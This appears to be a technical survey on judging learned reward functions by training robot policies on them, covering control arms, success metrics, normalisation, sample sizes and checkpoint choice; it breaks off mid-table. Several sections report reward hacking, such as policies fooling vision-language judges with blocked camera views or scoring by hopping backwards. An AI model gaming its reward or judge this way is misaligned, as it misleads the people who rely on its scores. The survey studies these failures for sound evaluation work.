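# Evaluating learned reward functions by task success: metrics, checkpoints and independent training runs

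## Learned reward functions and the test of training a policy on them

A learned reward function scores an agent's behaviour so that engineers can train the agent on those scores. An algorithm infers the function from data, or a language model writes it, so people don't have to write it by hand. Researchers usually evaluate the function by training an agent on it and measuring how often the agent completes the intended task. This success rate depends on the training as well as on the reward function, which makes it harder to interpret.

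### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation from its environment, such as a camera image or a set of joint angles, and takes an action. It then receives a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a neural network, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. One attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end, is an episode. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards weighted down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

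$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return.

Some tasks come with a reward, such as the score in a video game, but most do not. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out that even inserting a peg using camera images requires a reward that engineers usually have to learn from data. A sparse reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, states the goal exactly, but a policy that has never succeeded receives only zeros, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore write dense rewards, which also reward progress such as moving the gripper closer to the peg. They mostly find these by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had arrived at their latest reward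 that way.

### Where learned rewards come from

One source is human comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a neural network $\hat r$ (a reward model) to the answers, using the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

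$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, and $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$. If the reward model gives the first clip a total of 3 and the second a total of 2, the formula gives a 73% probability that a person will prefer the first. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to minimise the sum of $-\log \hat P$ over the choices people made, which makes those choices as probable as possible under the model. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the comparison is obvious.

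The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so adding the same constant to the reward at every step does not change the result for clips of equal length. The zero point of the reward scale is therefore arbitrary, so a higher return under one reward model than under another does not show which model is better. Comparing the models requires a measure that is independent of both.

Reward functions can also be learned from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. As Gleave and colleagues note, many rewards meet this requirement. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. Each method therefore needs a further rule for choosing among these rewards.

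Language models now write reward functions as code. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 receives a simulator's source code and a short description of the task, and returns a reward function in Python. In each of five rounds, the system samples 16 functions, trains a policy on each, keeps the one with the best task score and asks GPT-4 to improve it. The search therefore selects reward functions by the same test that is used to evaluate the final one.

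Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can score a video of a robot directly. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies two of them. Robometer takes eight frames of an attempt plus the instruction and outputs a probability of success. RoboReward-8B grades the attempt from 1 to 5.

### The policy-training test

Whatever its source, a reward function $r$ goes through the same procedure:

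1. Freeze $r$, so that it no longer changes.
2. Fix a learning algorithm $L$, together with its settings, its training budget, the environment and the policy from which training starts.
3. Pick a training seed $s$, the number that fixes the run's pseudo-random choices (initial network weights, exploratory actions), and train. The product is a policy, $L(r, s)$.
4. Score that policy with a success metric $F$, which measures whether the intended task got done and makes no use of $r$. Eight successes in ten evaluation episodes give $F = 0.8$.
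5. Repeat with other training seeds and summarise the scores.

The quality of the reward, on this account, is

$$Q(r) = \operatorname{summary}_{s}\, F(L(r, s)),$$

where the summary is most often the mean over seeds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems that write rewards with language models, states the designer's aim in nearly the same form, as finding the reward that maximises the expected value of $F$. It traces the formula to work by Singh, Lewis and Barto in 2009, who separated the reward that an agent learns from and the fitness by which its designer judges the result.

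Under this definition, $r$ does not have to resemble $F$. A reward that gives credit for reaching and gripping may produce more successful lifts than one that gives credit only for lifting. Sorg, Singh and Lewis claim more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a well-designed internal reward that differs from the designer's goal can help an agent serve that goal better.

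The scores can vary widely. In one run of Eureka on a simulated button-pressing task, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reproduces, the language model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the checks on their code. A policy trained on the best reward pressed the button in 89% of attempts and one trained on the worst never did, results that would have been hard to predict by reading the code.

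Freezing the reward in step 1 matters because many systems learn the reward and the policy together. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while the policy trained, so their final policy was shaped by a series of reward models, not just the last one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that good behaviour from such a policy does not establish that the final reward is sound. They freeze the reward and train a newly initialised policy on it, which is known as a retraining test.

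### Why the score is relative

$Q(r)$ depends on both $L$ and the environment, so changing either one can change a reward's score and how two rewards rank against each other.

The most direct evidence comes from Booth and colleagues, who call the combination of algorithm, settings and environment a learning context. Their test environment is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the success metric counts the time steps it spends without hunger. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The team trained agents on 5,196 such functions with the Q-learning algorithm and ranked the functions by the agents' scores. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The two rankings had a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.07,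 where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. When the team compared rankings of 107 expert-written reward functions between pairs of four algorithms, the correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

Some of that disorder is probably noise, since each score averaged only ten runs and many of the rewards may have been close to tied. But the most extreme differences persisted in further runs. The team trained policies on one reward 1,000 times at each discount factor, and the mean score was between about 5,000 and 20,000 at 0.99 and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8. Another reward had scored 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C. On 30 further runs, the averages were roughly 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still very large, though smaller, as one would expect after selecting the most extreme pair.

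Booth and colleagues counted success over all of training, so fast learning raised scores a great deal, and scores of the finished policies might well agree better. They define a reward as overfit to one learning context if some other reward does worse in that context but better across a wider range of contexts, and this definition does not depend on counting success over all of training.

The training budget has the same kind of effect. In the Atari games Seaquest and Qbert, Christiano and colleagues found that policies trained on a reward model fitted to simulated preferences learned more slowly than policies trained on the true game score, but eventually performed nearly as well. Stopping training early would therefore make the learned reward look much worse than the true score.

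With a powerful learner, different reward functions can produce equally successful policies. The benchmark in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* deliberately uses a modest learner for its simulated arm tasks, the standard algorithm PPO at default settings, because a stronger one solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward.

Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to write rewards for the grid, then computed the best policy for each reward directly so that chance variation in training would not affect the comparison. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the intended behaviour, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. In the cases that failed, the best policy typically stayed at the water and drank, because the reward for not being thirsty outweighed a long walk to the food.

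A claim that a reward "works" is therefore incomplete without its learning context.

### The objection that the test confounds two things

In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues object to the whole method because of this dependence. They argue that the test conflates the quality of the reward with the effectiveness of the training. A good reward can look poor because the algorithm was unstable, its settings were wrong or the seed was unlucky. Reward hacking, in which a policy scores highly on the reward without doing the intended task, can make a flawed reward look strong. Gleave and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2020 about what they call the "rollout method", and sorted its errors into false negatives and false positives.

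Judging a reward function by success rate alone can produce false negatives, because a policy's failure does not show whether the reward or the training caused it.

A policy that hacks the learned reward increases its return, but $F$ does not use $r$, so the success rate should stay low and the test should catch the fault. Hacking produces a false positive when the evaluator reports the return itself, or when $F$ has a loophole of its own. The second case occurs in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which uses the reward supplied with HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, to evaluate policies trained on other rewards. Of 67 filmed attempts at walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the available HumanoidBench reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies reached comparable scores by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

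Gleave and colleagues describe a different false positive, in which the behaviour is right but the reward is wrong. In their example, a shopper likes apricots, tolerates plums and hates durians. A robot trained on a reward that ranks apricots first, durians second and plums last will buy apricots, and so will pass any success metric. The error shows only when the shop has no apricots and the robot buys durians instead of plums.

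### Reference points: the control arm and the starting policy

The standard way to address the false negative is to add a control arm of further runs with the same algorithm, settings, budget and starting policy but a different reward. The control usually trains on the ground-truth reward, which defines the task in the simulator and which the reward learner never saw. If the control succeeds where the learned reward fails, the algorithm was able to learn the task, and the failure can be attributed to the learned reward, at least in that learning context.

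Christiano and colleagues were already testing learned rewards by training policies on them in 2017, and they plotted the results beside those of ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues ran the test in a simulated maze, where returns are negative and closer to zero is better. Policies trained on the ground-truth reward scored −5.99, and those trained on a reward learned from preferences did nearly as well, at −6.62. Policies trained on a reward from one version of a method that learns from demonstrations scored −28.5. The same reinforcement learning algorithm had solved the maze with another reward, so bad luck in policy training probably doesn't explain the −28.5.

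The second reference point is the starting policy's score before any training on the reward. For a randomly initialised network this is often close to zero, and leaving it out does little harm. It matters more when the starting policy already has some skill. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a robot policy that could open the correct drawer in 17.2% of simulated attempts. Training on the reward model Robometer raised that by 10.2 percentage points, to about 27%. A control arm trained on the simulator's own signal of task completion gained 13.9 points, ending at about 31%. The 27% would look poor on its own, but Robometer produced nearly three quarters of the improvement in success rate that the true signal did. The uncertainty interval on the gap between them only just reaches zero.

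Some automated searches start training on each new candidate reward from the best policy so far. A candidate that led to no improvement could then still finish with a good score, because the starting policy already had one. Subtracting the starting policy's score shows how much the policy improved under the new reward.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a robot arm has to put a cube in a bowl. Its starting policy, trained on a few demonstrations, succeeds in 10% of evaluation episodes. After training on a learned reward, its success rate averages 22% over several runs. The interpretation of that 22% depends on the control condition.

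| Situation | Starting policy | Learned reward | Ground-truth reward (control arm) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The control succeeds | 10% | 22% | 80% | The learner can do the task; the learned reward is the weak part |
| The control fails too | 10% | 22% | 24% | No verdict on the learned reward |
| Only the control fails | 10% | 60% | 24% | The learned reward trains better than the ground truth does |

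In the top row, the learned reward produced a gain of 12 points, 17% of the control's 70-point gain, which makes it a bad reward for this learner.

Now suppose the control reaches only 24%, with the learned reward unchanged. The same 12 points are now 86% of the control's gain, and a paper that reported only this ratio would make the reward look excellent. But the ratio divides one small gain by another, so a few lucky episodes could change it a lot. The learner can barely do the task even with the correct reward, perhaps because the ground-truth reward is too sparse, the training budget is too small, or the code has a bug. A success rate of 22% would be unsurprising whether the learned reward was superb or worthless.

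The remedy is to improve the control first, by training longer or changing the algorithm until the ground-truth reward produces a competent policy, and then to rerun both arms. The learned reward was good all along if its policy now reaches 75%, but not if it stays at 22% while the control reaches 80%.

If the policy trained on the learned reward succeeds, that success still counts when the control, trained on the true score, fails. The driving game Enduro is a real example of the bottom row. The learner rarely overtakes another car by random exploration, so it learns little from the true score. The human judges in Christiano and colleagues' study tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the policy trained on their preferences beat the control.

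### What the reference points leave open

The Enduro result also shows that a policy trained on a learned reward can outscore the control arm. On their robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues got slightly better results with 1,400 simulated comparisons than with the true reward. On one of Eureka's two groups of tasks, Ma and colleagues scaled scores so that policies trained directly on the success metric, which defines the task, score zero and policies trained on a dense reward written by human experts score one. Researchers who compare a learned reward with "the ground-truth reward" should state whether that reward was sparse or dense, since the two can set very different standards.

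A harder problem is that the control rules out the learner as the cause of failure only for the reward the control used. Rankings carry over poorly between learning contexts, so an algorithm that works well with the ground truth may still suit the learned reward badly. The algorithm's settings can introduce the same bias. In the Eureka experiments, the PPO settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards. Eureka's rewards still outperformed them on 83% of 29 tasks, which is more impressive given that disadvantage. Had Eureka's rewards done worse, the tuning could have been the cause, and the control arm could not have ruled it out. Tuning each arm separately with equal effort would be fairer but would take more work.

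The environment can also leak information about the task. If an episode ends when a robot falls over, a constant reward of +1 per step will train the robot to stay upright, even though the reward itself contains no information about the task. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings for this reason, so that the agent's only source of information about the task was human feedback. Where the endings have to stay, training policies on a constant reward as a control would show how much of the success came from the environment.

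Outside simulators and games, there may be no ground-truth reward to train a comparison policy on. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward, and had only videos and human judgement as evidence.

Testing rewards this way also takes a lot of computing. Each score requires a full training run, each reward requires several, and the control requires as many again, although one control arm can serve any number of candidate rewards in the same learning context. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 93 reward searches on the humanoid tasks trained 40 policies each and took about 2,200 hours on H200 graphics processors, or roughly 35 minutes per policy. Booth and colleagues needed only 3 to 11 minutes per agent for their deep learning algorithms, but testing all 5,196 of their rewards ten times with each of three such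 algorithms would have taken at least 7,800 hours, so they cut the set to 107. Wang and colleagues consider the computing requirements prohibitive for large language models and propose PPAC, a metric that does not require reinforcement learning on the candidate reward.

Pressure to save compute leads researchers to do fewer and shorter training runs, but the control arm needs a capable learner and ample training to succeed. The learner also can't be so capable that it succeeds whatever the reward, because the test then couldn't separate good rewards from mediocre ones. Finding a setup that meets both requirements takes some trial runs on the ground-truth reward before the first test of a learned one.

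## Choosing the measure of task success

The policy-training test needs a success metric $F$, and evaluators can choose from several. Their choice affects a reward's score and can reverse the ranking of two rewards.

### Return and binary success

The ground-truth return is the easiest measure to obtain in a simulator. It sums the task's own reward over every time step, so it distinguishes a policy that nearly succeeds from one that does nothing. But a policy can collect a high return without ever finishing the task.

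Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, found that average return and success rate ranked two algorithms differently on a task where a three-fingered robot had to lift a cube to a target position and orientation. An attempt succeeded if the cube ended within 2 cm and 22 degrees of the target. On one set of recordings, policies trained with the algorithm IQL earned an average return of 827, against 633 for the algorithm CRR, but CRR had the higher success rate. The IQL policies brought the cube closer to the target on average, but they often got it close without meeting the tolerance.

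The reward for a simpler task, pushing the cube to a spot on the floor, shows how this can happen. With the cube $d$ metres from its target, the reward at each step is

$$\frac{4}{e^{30d} + 2 + e^{-30d}}$$

This equals 1 at the target and about 0.82 at a distance of 3 cm. A policy that leaves the cube 3 cm away therefore earns about 82% of the maximum reward at every step but has a success rate of zero.

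Binary success scores an episode 1 if it meets a fixed condition and 0 otherwise, and the success rate is the average over episodes. This rate is easy to understand, but a near miss and a motionless robot both score 0. *ManipScope* (2026) points out that it also omits the type of failure, such as picking up the wrong object.

Evaluators also have to choose the condition that counts as success. For opening a cabinet drawer, Ma and colleagues required an opening of more than 0.39 in the simulator's units. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) required only 0.35 and scored the fraction of time steps in which the condition was met. Under that rule, a robot could score 50% by taking half of every episode to open the drawer, or by opening it immediately in half its episodes and never in the rest.

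A precise metric can still leave out part of what people want. Ma and colleagues scored a simulated humanoid by its running speed. They then had a language model revise the reward using written human feedback, and the resulting policy ran a little slower. After watching videos of both policies, a large majority of 20 users preferred the slower one.

### Graded progress and learning speed

Graded measures give partial credit. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, reports the binary success rate and the share of workpieces that the robot transferred. A second version of this share also counts the workpieces that were in place at the start, so it falls if the robot knocks one out. According to *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025), each episode in the CALVIN benchmark is a chain of instructions, and the score is the number completed in order before the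 first error.

On physical robots, the person running the trials can record progress on a checklist. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, did this for a two-armed robot that had to flip and serve a pancake. One policy succeeded in 4 of 23 attempts (17%). The checklist showed that it flipped the pancake all 23 times but then picked it up only 5 times, so an engineer would know to work on the pick-up.

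A metric that gives partial credit has to weight each part of the task, and those weights may not be clear from an average score. In one of the two-handed tasks that Ma and colleagues used, the robot pushes two blocks to separate targets. The metric gives 1 if both blocks arrive, 0.5 if only the left one does and 0 if only the right one does. An average score of 0.5 could mean that the robot finishes the task half the time, or that it always delivers the left block and never moves the right one. The paper describes the metrics for this group of tasks as all binary, so most readers would take the score for a success rate.

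Another option is learning speed, measured as the number of training steps before the policy first reaches a chosen success rate, such as 50%. This can separate two rewards that both eventually lead to good policies. However, it ignores everything after the threshold and is undefined for runs that never reach it. Leaving those runs out favours unreliable rewards. For example, one reward might reach the threshold in only one run out of five, after a million steps, while another reaches it in all five, after two million on average. If the failed runs are left out, the first reward appears to be twice as fast.

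Small evaluations also make it too easy to cross the threshold by chance. A policy with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten episodes. If the evaluator tests the policy every few thousand steps, its measured success rate will probably reach 50% long before its true rate does.

### Success at any time or at the end

Meta-World is a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Each task has a success flag that is 1 when the robot has accomplished the task and 0 otherwise. Under Meta-World's *Evaluation* guide, an episode counts as a success if the flag is 1 at any point, not just at the end.

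Suppose a robot arm has 500 steps to push a puck onto a target. The puck reaches the target at step 180, but the arm knocks it away at step 200. This episode is a success under the any-time rule and a failure under an end-of-episode rule. The guide's sample code would never reach step 200, because its loop stops at the first success.

The two rules can rank rewards in opposite orders. In this invented example, each reward has trained one policy, and the evaluator runs 100 episodes with each:

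| Policy trained on | Puck reaches the target | Puck is there at the end | Any-time success | End-of-episode success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 90 episodes | 30 episodes | 90% | 30% |
| Reward B | 70 episodes | 65 episodes | 70% | 65% |

The two rules can also rank real datasets in opposite orders. Gürtler and colleagues calculated both rates for their recordings of simulated cube lifting. One set, half from an expert policy and half from a weaker policy with added noise, had 93% any-time success and 50% success at the end. Another set, recorded with policies from many stages of training, had 84% and 68%.

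They also reported the expert half of the first set separately, at 98% and 88%. The weaker policy therefore reached the target pose at some point in about 88% of its episodes but ended there in only about 12%.

The right rule depends on the task. Pressing a button is a momentary event, so it is reasonable to count success at any time in the episode. A cup placed on a shelf is supposed to stay there, but the any-time rule would count the attempt as a success even if the cup then fell off. Under the end-of-episode rule, a robot fails if it holds an object in place for nearly the whole episode but slips on the last step. Gürtler and colleagues also report the share of time steps spent at the goal, which is less sensitive to a single moment. Another compromise is to require the robot to maintain the goal state for a fixed number of steps.

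Recent benchmarks still use different rules for judging success. *LIBERO-Industry* checks success at a final step fixed in advance, while *OpenRUA* (2026) counts a success even if the robot later undoes it. Success rates measured under different rules are not comparable, even when the tasks look alike.

When a policy often reaches the goal but rarely stays there, the reward may give too little credit for staying. The training set-up could also be responsible. If training episodes stop at the first success, training never covers what happens afterwards. Reporting both how often the policy reaches the goal and how often it stays there takes almost no extra work and reveals the problem.

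Any-time success also counts more accidental successes. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) describes a benchmark in which five of 200 scenarios registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had meaningfully acted. A policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. The researchers excluded those five scenarios and watched a recording of every other registered success. Running a do-nothing policy and a random policy through the evaluation first is an easy way to find such errors.

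### Normalised scores

Returns from different tasks have different scales, so researchers often normalise them before averaging. The software library imitation, which implements algorithms that learn from demonstrations, uses a random policy and an expert as its reference points. The formula in imitation's *Benchmark Summary* is

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{expert} - \text{random}}$$

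On the normalised scale, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. AIRL, an algorithm that infers a reward from demonstrations, earned returns of 2,486 on a simulated four-legged robot and 1,155 on a two-legged one. Its normalised scores were 0.98 and 0.46, so it nearly matched the expert on the first task but got less than halfway from random to expert performance on the second. A policy can outperform the expert, and several scores in the summary are slightly above 1.

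Ma and colleagues use a different scale for one of their two groups of tasks, the human-normalised score:

$$\frac{\text{Method} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

"Sparse" is the score of policies trained directly on the task metric $F$, and "Human" is the score of policies trained on the experts' reward. The name "Sparse" is misleading for several of these tasks because their $F$ is not sparse. For the humanoid, $F$ measures forward progress at each step, and for a hovering drone, it is the negative distance to the target. A score of 0 can therefore be a high standard.

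Because of the absolute value in the denominator, the human reward scores −1 if it does worse than "Sparse", so a score of 1 no longer stands for human performance.

Cardenoso and Caarls instead set zero at the performance of the simulator's original reward. Readers need to know what 0 and 1 stand for to interpret a normalised score.

A bigger problem arises when the two reference points are close together. The figures below are invented, and the last column uses the human-normalised formula.

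| Task | Sparse | Human | New reward | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1 to 4, each | 20% | 80% | 68% | 0.8 |
| Task 5 | 40% | 42% | 60% | 10 |
| Average over the five tasks | 24% | 72.4% | 66.4% | 2.64 |

The new reward is worse than the human one on four of the five tasks, and its average success rate is six points lower. But its average normalised score is 2.64, because on Task 5 the formula divides a 20-point gain by a 2-point gap. That gap is a noisy measurement. If the human reward had scored 41% on Task 5, the normalised score there would have been 20 and the average 4.64.

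Ma and colleagues had several outliers of this sort. They limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before calculating the 52% average improvement in their abstract. In the invented example, the same limit reduces the average to 1.24, which still makes the new reward look better than the human one. The lower limit also turns every result worse than "Sparse" into a zero. Publishing each task's raw scores beside the normalised ones lets readers see where an average comes from. Normalising adds little for tasks that already have a success rate, and Ma and colleagues reported success rates directly for their second group of tasks.

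### Floors and ceilings

A success rate cannot rank two rewards if both produce 0% or both produce 100%. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies from scratch on the outputs of various vision-language reward models. The models that do not write out their reasoning produced close to zero success on every task outside Meta-World. Some of these models may well be better than others, but success rates this low cannot be used to rank them.

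When success rates are near zero but the control arm succeeds, a graded measure of progress can show whether one failing reward gets the robot further than another. Evaluators can also make the task easier by starting training from a partly skilled policy. Schroeder and colleagues started from a pre-trained robot policy that did what they wanted 2% of the time. Training with their reward model raised that to a median of 12%, in a setting where a sparse reward failed entirely.

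When success rates are near their maximum, evaluators can tighten the tolerance, use harder starting positions or compare how fast and how smoothly the robot works. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe two successful attempts by one policy at a bowl-pushing task. The first took 4 seconds. The second took 15, and the arm waved about above the bowl. Evaluators should choose these measures before they see any results, or they will be tempted to pick the one that favours their own reward.

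A policy that succeeds in every one of a few episodes may still have room to improve. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. By symmetry, 20 failures in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as high as 16.8%.

### The error from a limited number of episodes

If a fixed policy succeeds with probability $p$ and the $n$ evaluation episodes are independent, the standard error of its measured success rate is

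$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The error is largest at $p = 0.5$, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. After 0 successes in 10 episodes, it gives an error of zero, as if the policy could never succeed. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* uses the Wilson interval for this reason, which in that case runs from 0% to 28%.

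| Evaluation episodes | Standard error at 50% | 95% Wilson interval at 50% | Standard error at 90% | 95% Wilson interval at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 24% to 76% | 9.5 points | 60% to 98% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 40% to 60% | 3.0 points | 83% to 94% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 46% to 54% | 1.3 points | 87% to 92% |

With ten episodes, an evaluator can distinguish a policy that nearly always works from one that nearly never does, but can tell little else. Comparing two policies takes more episodes than measuring one. According to *Physical AI*, an evaluator needs about 356 trials per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 60% and 70%.

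These figures assume independent episodes. Trials on one robot can share a badly placed camera or a worn gripper, which makes the real uncertainty larger. For claims about new objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that the number of objects matters, not the number of attempts. A hundred attempts with the same mug give little evidence about other mugs. Similarly, Metaworld evaluates a multi-task policy on 50 goal positions per task, all of which appeared in training. Repeating those episodes would measure performance on these positions more precisely but add no evidence about others.

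The formula also covers only one finished policy. A second training run on the same reward could produce a much better or worse policy, and running more evaluation episodes on the first policy does not reduce that uncertainty.

### Why the metric must be independent of the reward

The test can detect reward hacking only because $F$ does not use $r$. Schroeder and colleagues show how large the error would be if $F$ depended on $r$. They compared "perceived success", the progress each reward model estimated, with the true reward in the simulator. When GPT-5 or one of the Gemini models supplied the reward, many policies ended with high perceived success and almost no true success. The models mistook a blocked camera view for a lifted object, or a gripper near an object for a grasp, and the policies learned to produce those scenes.

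The team also sorted failures by hand in a sample of 100 attempts. False perception of success was the main error in 42% of the failures with GPT-5 and 38% with Gemini-3-Pro, compared with 9% with their own model, SOLE-R1. The 9% deserves some caution because they were grading their own model. The simulator provided the true reward, so the gap between perceived and true success does not depend on their judgement.

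A learned success detector is attractive for real robots, where there is often no simulator state to check. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer questions such as whether a robot had inserted a gear. Human raters provided the training answers, and a majority vote settled disagreements. For tasks defined by a final state, the detector classifies the first and last clips, and the episode counts as a success only if the first shows failure and the last shows success.

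For tasks defined by a behaviour, an episode counts as successful if any clip is positive, so the chance of a false success grows with the number of clips. If a detector wrongly reports success in 5% of clips and its errors are independent, an unsuccessful episode of ten clips has a 40% chance of being counted as successful.

Even a good detector distorts success rates. Let $a$ be the share of real successes that it accepts and $b$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. A policy with true success rate $p$ then receives a measured rate of

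$$ap + b(1-p)$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, a policy that succeeds 5% of the time appears to succeed 14% of the time. An evaluator who knows $a$ and $b$ can correct for this, but only if they stay the same for the policy under test. Training a policy on the detector's output pushes it toward failures that the detector accepts, so $b$ rises. If $b$ reaches 0.8, a policy that succeeds 5% of the time appears to succeed about 80% of the time.

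Using a second model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had similar patterns of error in the hand-sorted sample, so either might approve a policy that had learned to exploit the other.

Learned judges can work well when nobody has trained the policies against them. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a video model predicted what would happen when six existing robot policies acted, and GPT-5 judged success from the generated videos. Over 90 sessions per policy, the estimated success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. However, six policies are a small sample, and a high correlation would not reveal a constant bias. The result is also weak evidence about a policy trained for millions of steps to optimise a similar model's score.

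Cardenoso and Caarls keep reward selection separate from evaluation. In their system, language models write metrics and vote on the best reward. The researchers then score the chosen reward with fixed formulas that the system never used.

Human judges are slower, and they also disagree with each other. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of the three observers called this a failure and one a success. People may also make the same mistakes as the reward if the reward was learned from human comparisons of the same camera view. A second camera angle, or a direct check of where the object ended up, makes their verdict more independent of the reward.

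### Reporting results from real robots

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing detailed success criteria before the trials. Ideally, the person who designed the behaviour should write them, not the person who will judge it. "The robot poured the ice into the sink" is too vague. A better criterion requires the robot to pick up the cup, pour out all the ice and put the cup back without tipping it over.

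They also recommend alternating between policies within one session, without telling the evaluator which is running, and matching the starting conditions. In a shirt-folding task, one of their policies succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements. After the team reorganised the lab, it failed all eight attempts from the same arrangements. Had they tested the control condition before the move and the learned reward after it, they would have wrongly blamed the reward for the failures.

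Reports should give counts as well as percentages, a statistical analysis, and a description of the failures. Two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts, which is no meaningful difference. But when the first policy failed, it was mostly because it couldn't grasp the bar or dropped it, while the second picked up the bar every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place.

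*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* accepts this advice but objects that it sets no minimum number of trials. The pancake experiment supports the objection. The two best policies succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 attempts, a difference of almost 19 percentage points. Kress-Gazit and colleagues still calculated an 11% probability that the second policy was actually better. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends about 100 real trials for each reported rate, which keeps the margin of error to at most ten points. A team at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 trials per task and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation, but does not say how it derived those numbers.

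*Memory Without Curation* (2026) follows that team in plotting a distribution of plausible success rates for each policy instead of a single bar. If every rate is assumed equally likely before the trials, $s$ successes in $n$ trials give a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $n-s+1$.

A hundred trials per policy takes a lot of robot time when every reward needs several training runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reduces the number of trials needed by analysing results as they arrive, stopping a comparison once the evidence is strong enough, and by using graded scores, which give more information per trial than a yes or no. Ordinary significance tests do not allow this kind of early stopping, because an evaluator who keeps rerunning the test and stops at the first favourable result will find differences that do not exist.

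## Peak, final and averaged performance within a run

A training run produces a series of policies, and their success rates can rise and fall several times before the run ends. The reported result therefore depends on which checkpoint the evaluator uses, or which checkpoints' success rates the evaluator averages.

### Six rules for scoring the same runs

Suppose an evaluator trains $R$ policies on one reward, each with a different training seed, and saves $K$ evenly spaced checkpoints in each run. Let $F_{ij}$ be the measured success rate of checkpoint $j$ in run $i$. In this invented example there are three runs with five checkpoints each:

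| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 20% | 60% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Run 2 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Run 3 | 30% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Every policy improves and then gets worse, but at different times. Six common rules turn these 15 numbers into results between 50% and 83%:

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
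| Last checkpoint | $\frac{1}{R}\sum_i F_{iK}$ | 50.0% |
| Mean of the last $k$ checkpoints (here $k=2$) | $\frac{1}{Rk}\sum_i \sum_{j=K-k+1}^{K} F_{ij}$ | 56.7% |
| Each run's best checkpoint, averaged over runs | $\frac{1}{R}\sum_i \max_j F_{ij}$ | 83.3% |
| Best point of the averaged curve | $\max_j \frac{1}{R}\sum_i F_{ij}$ | 66.7% |
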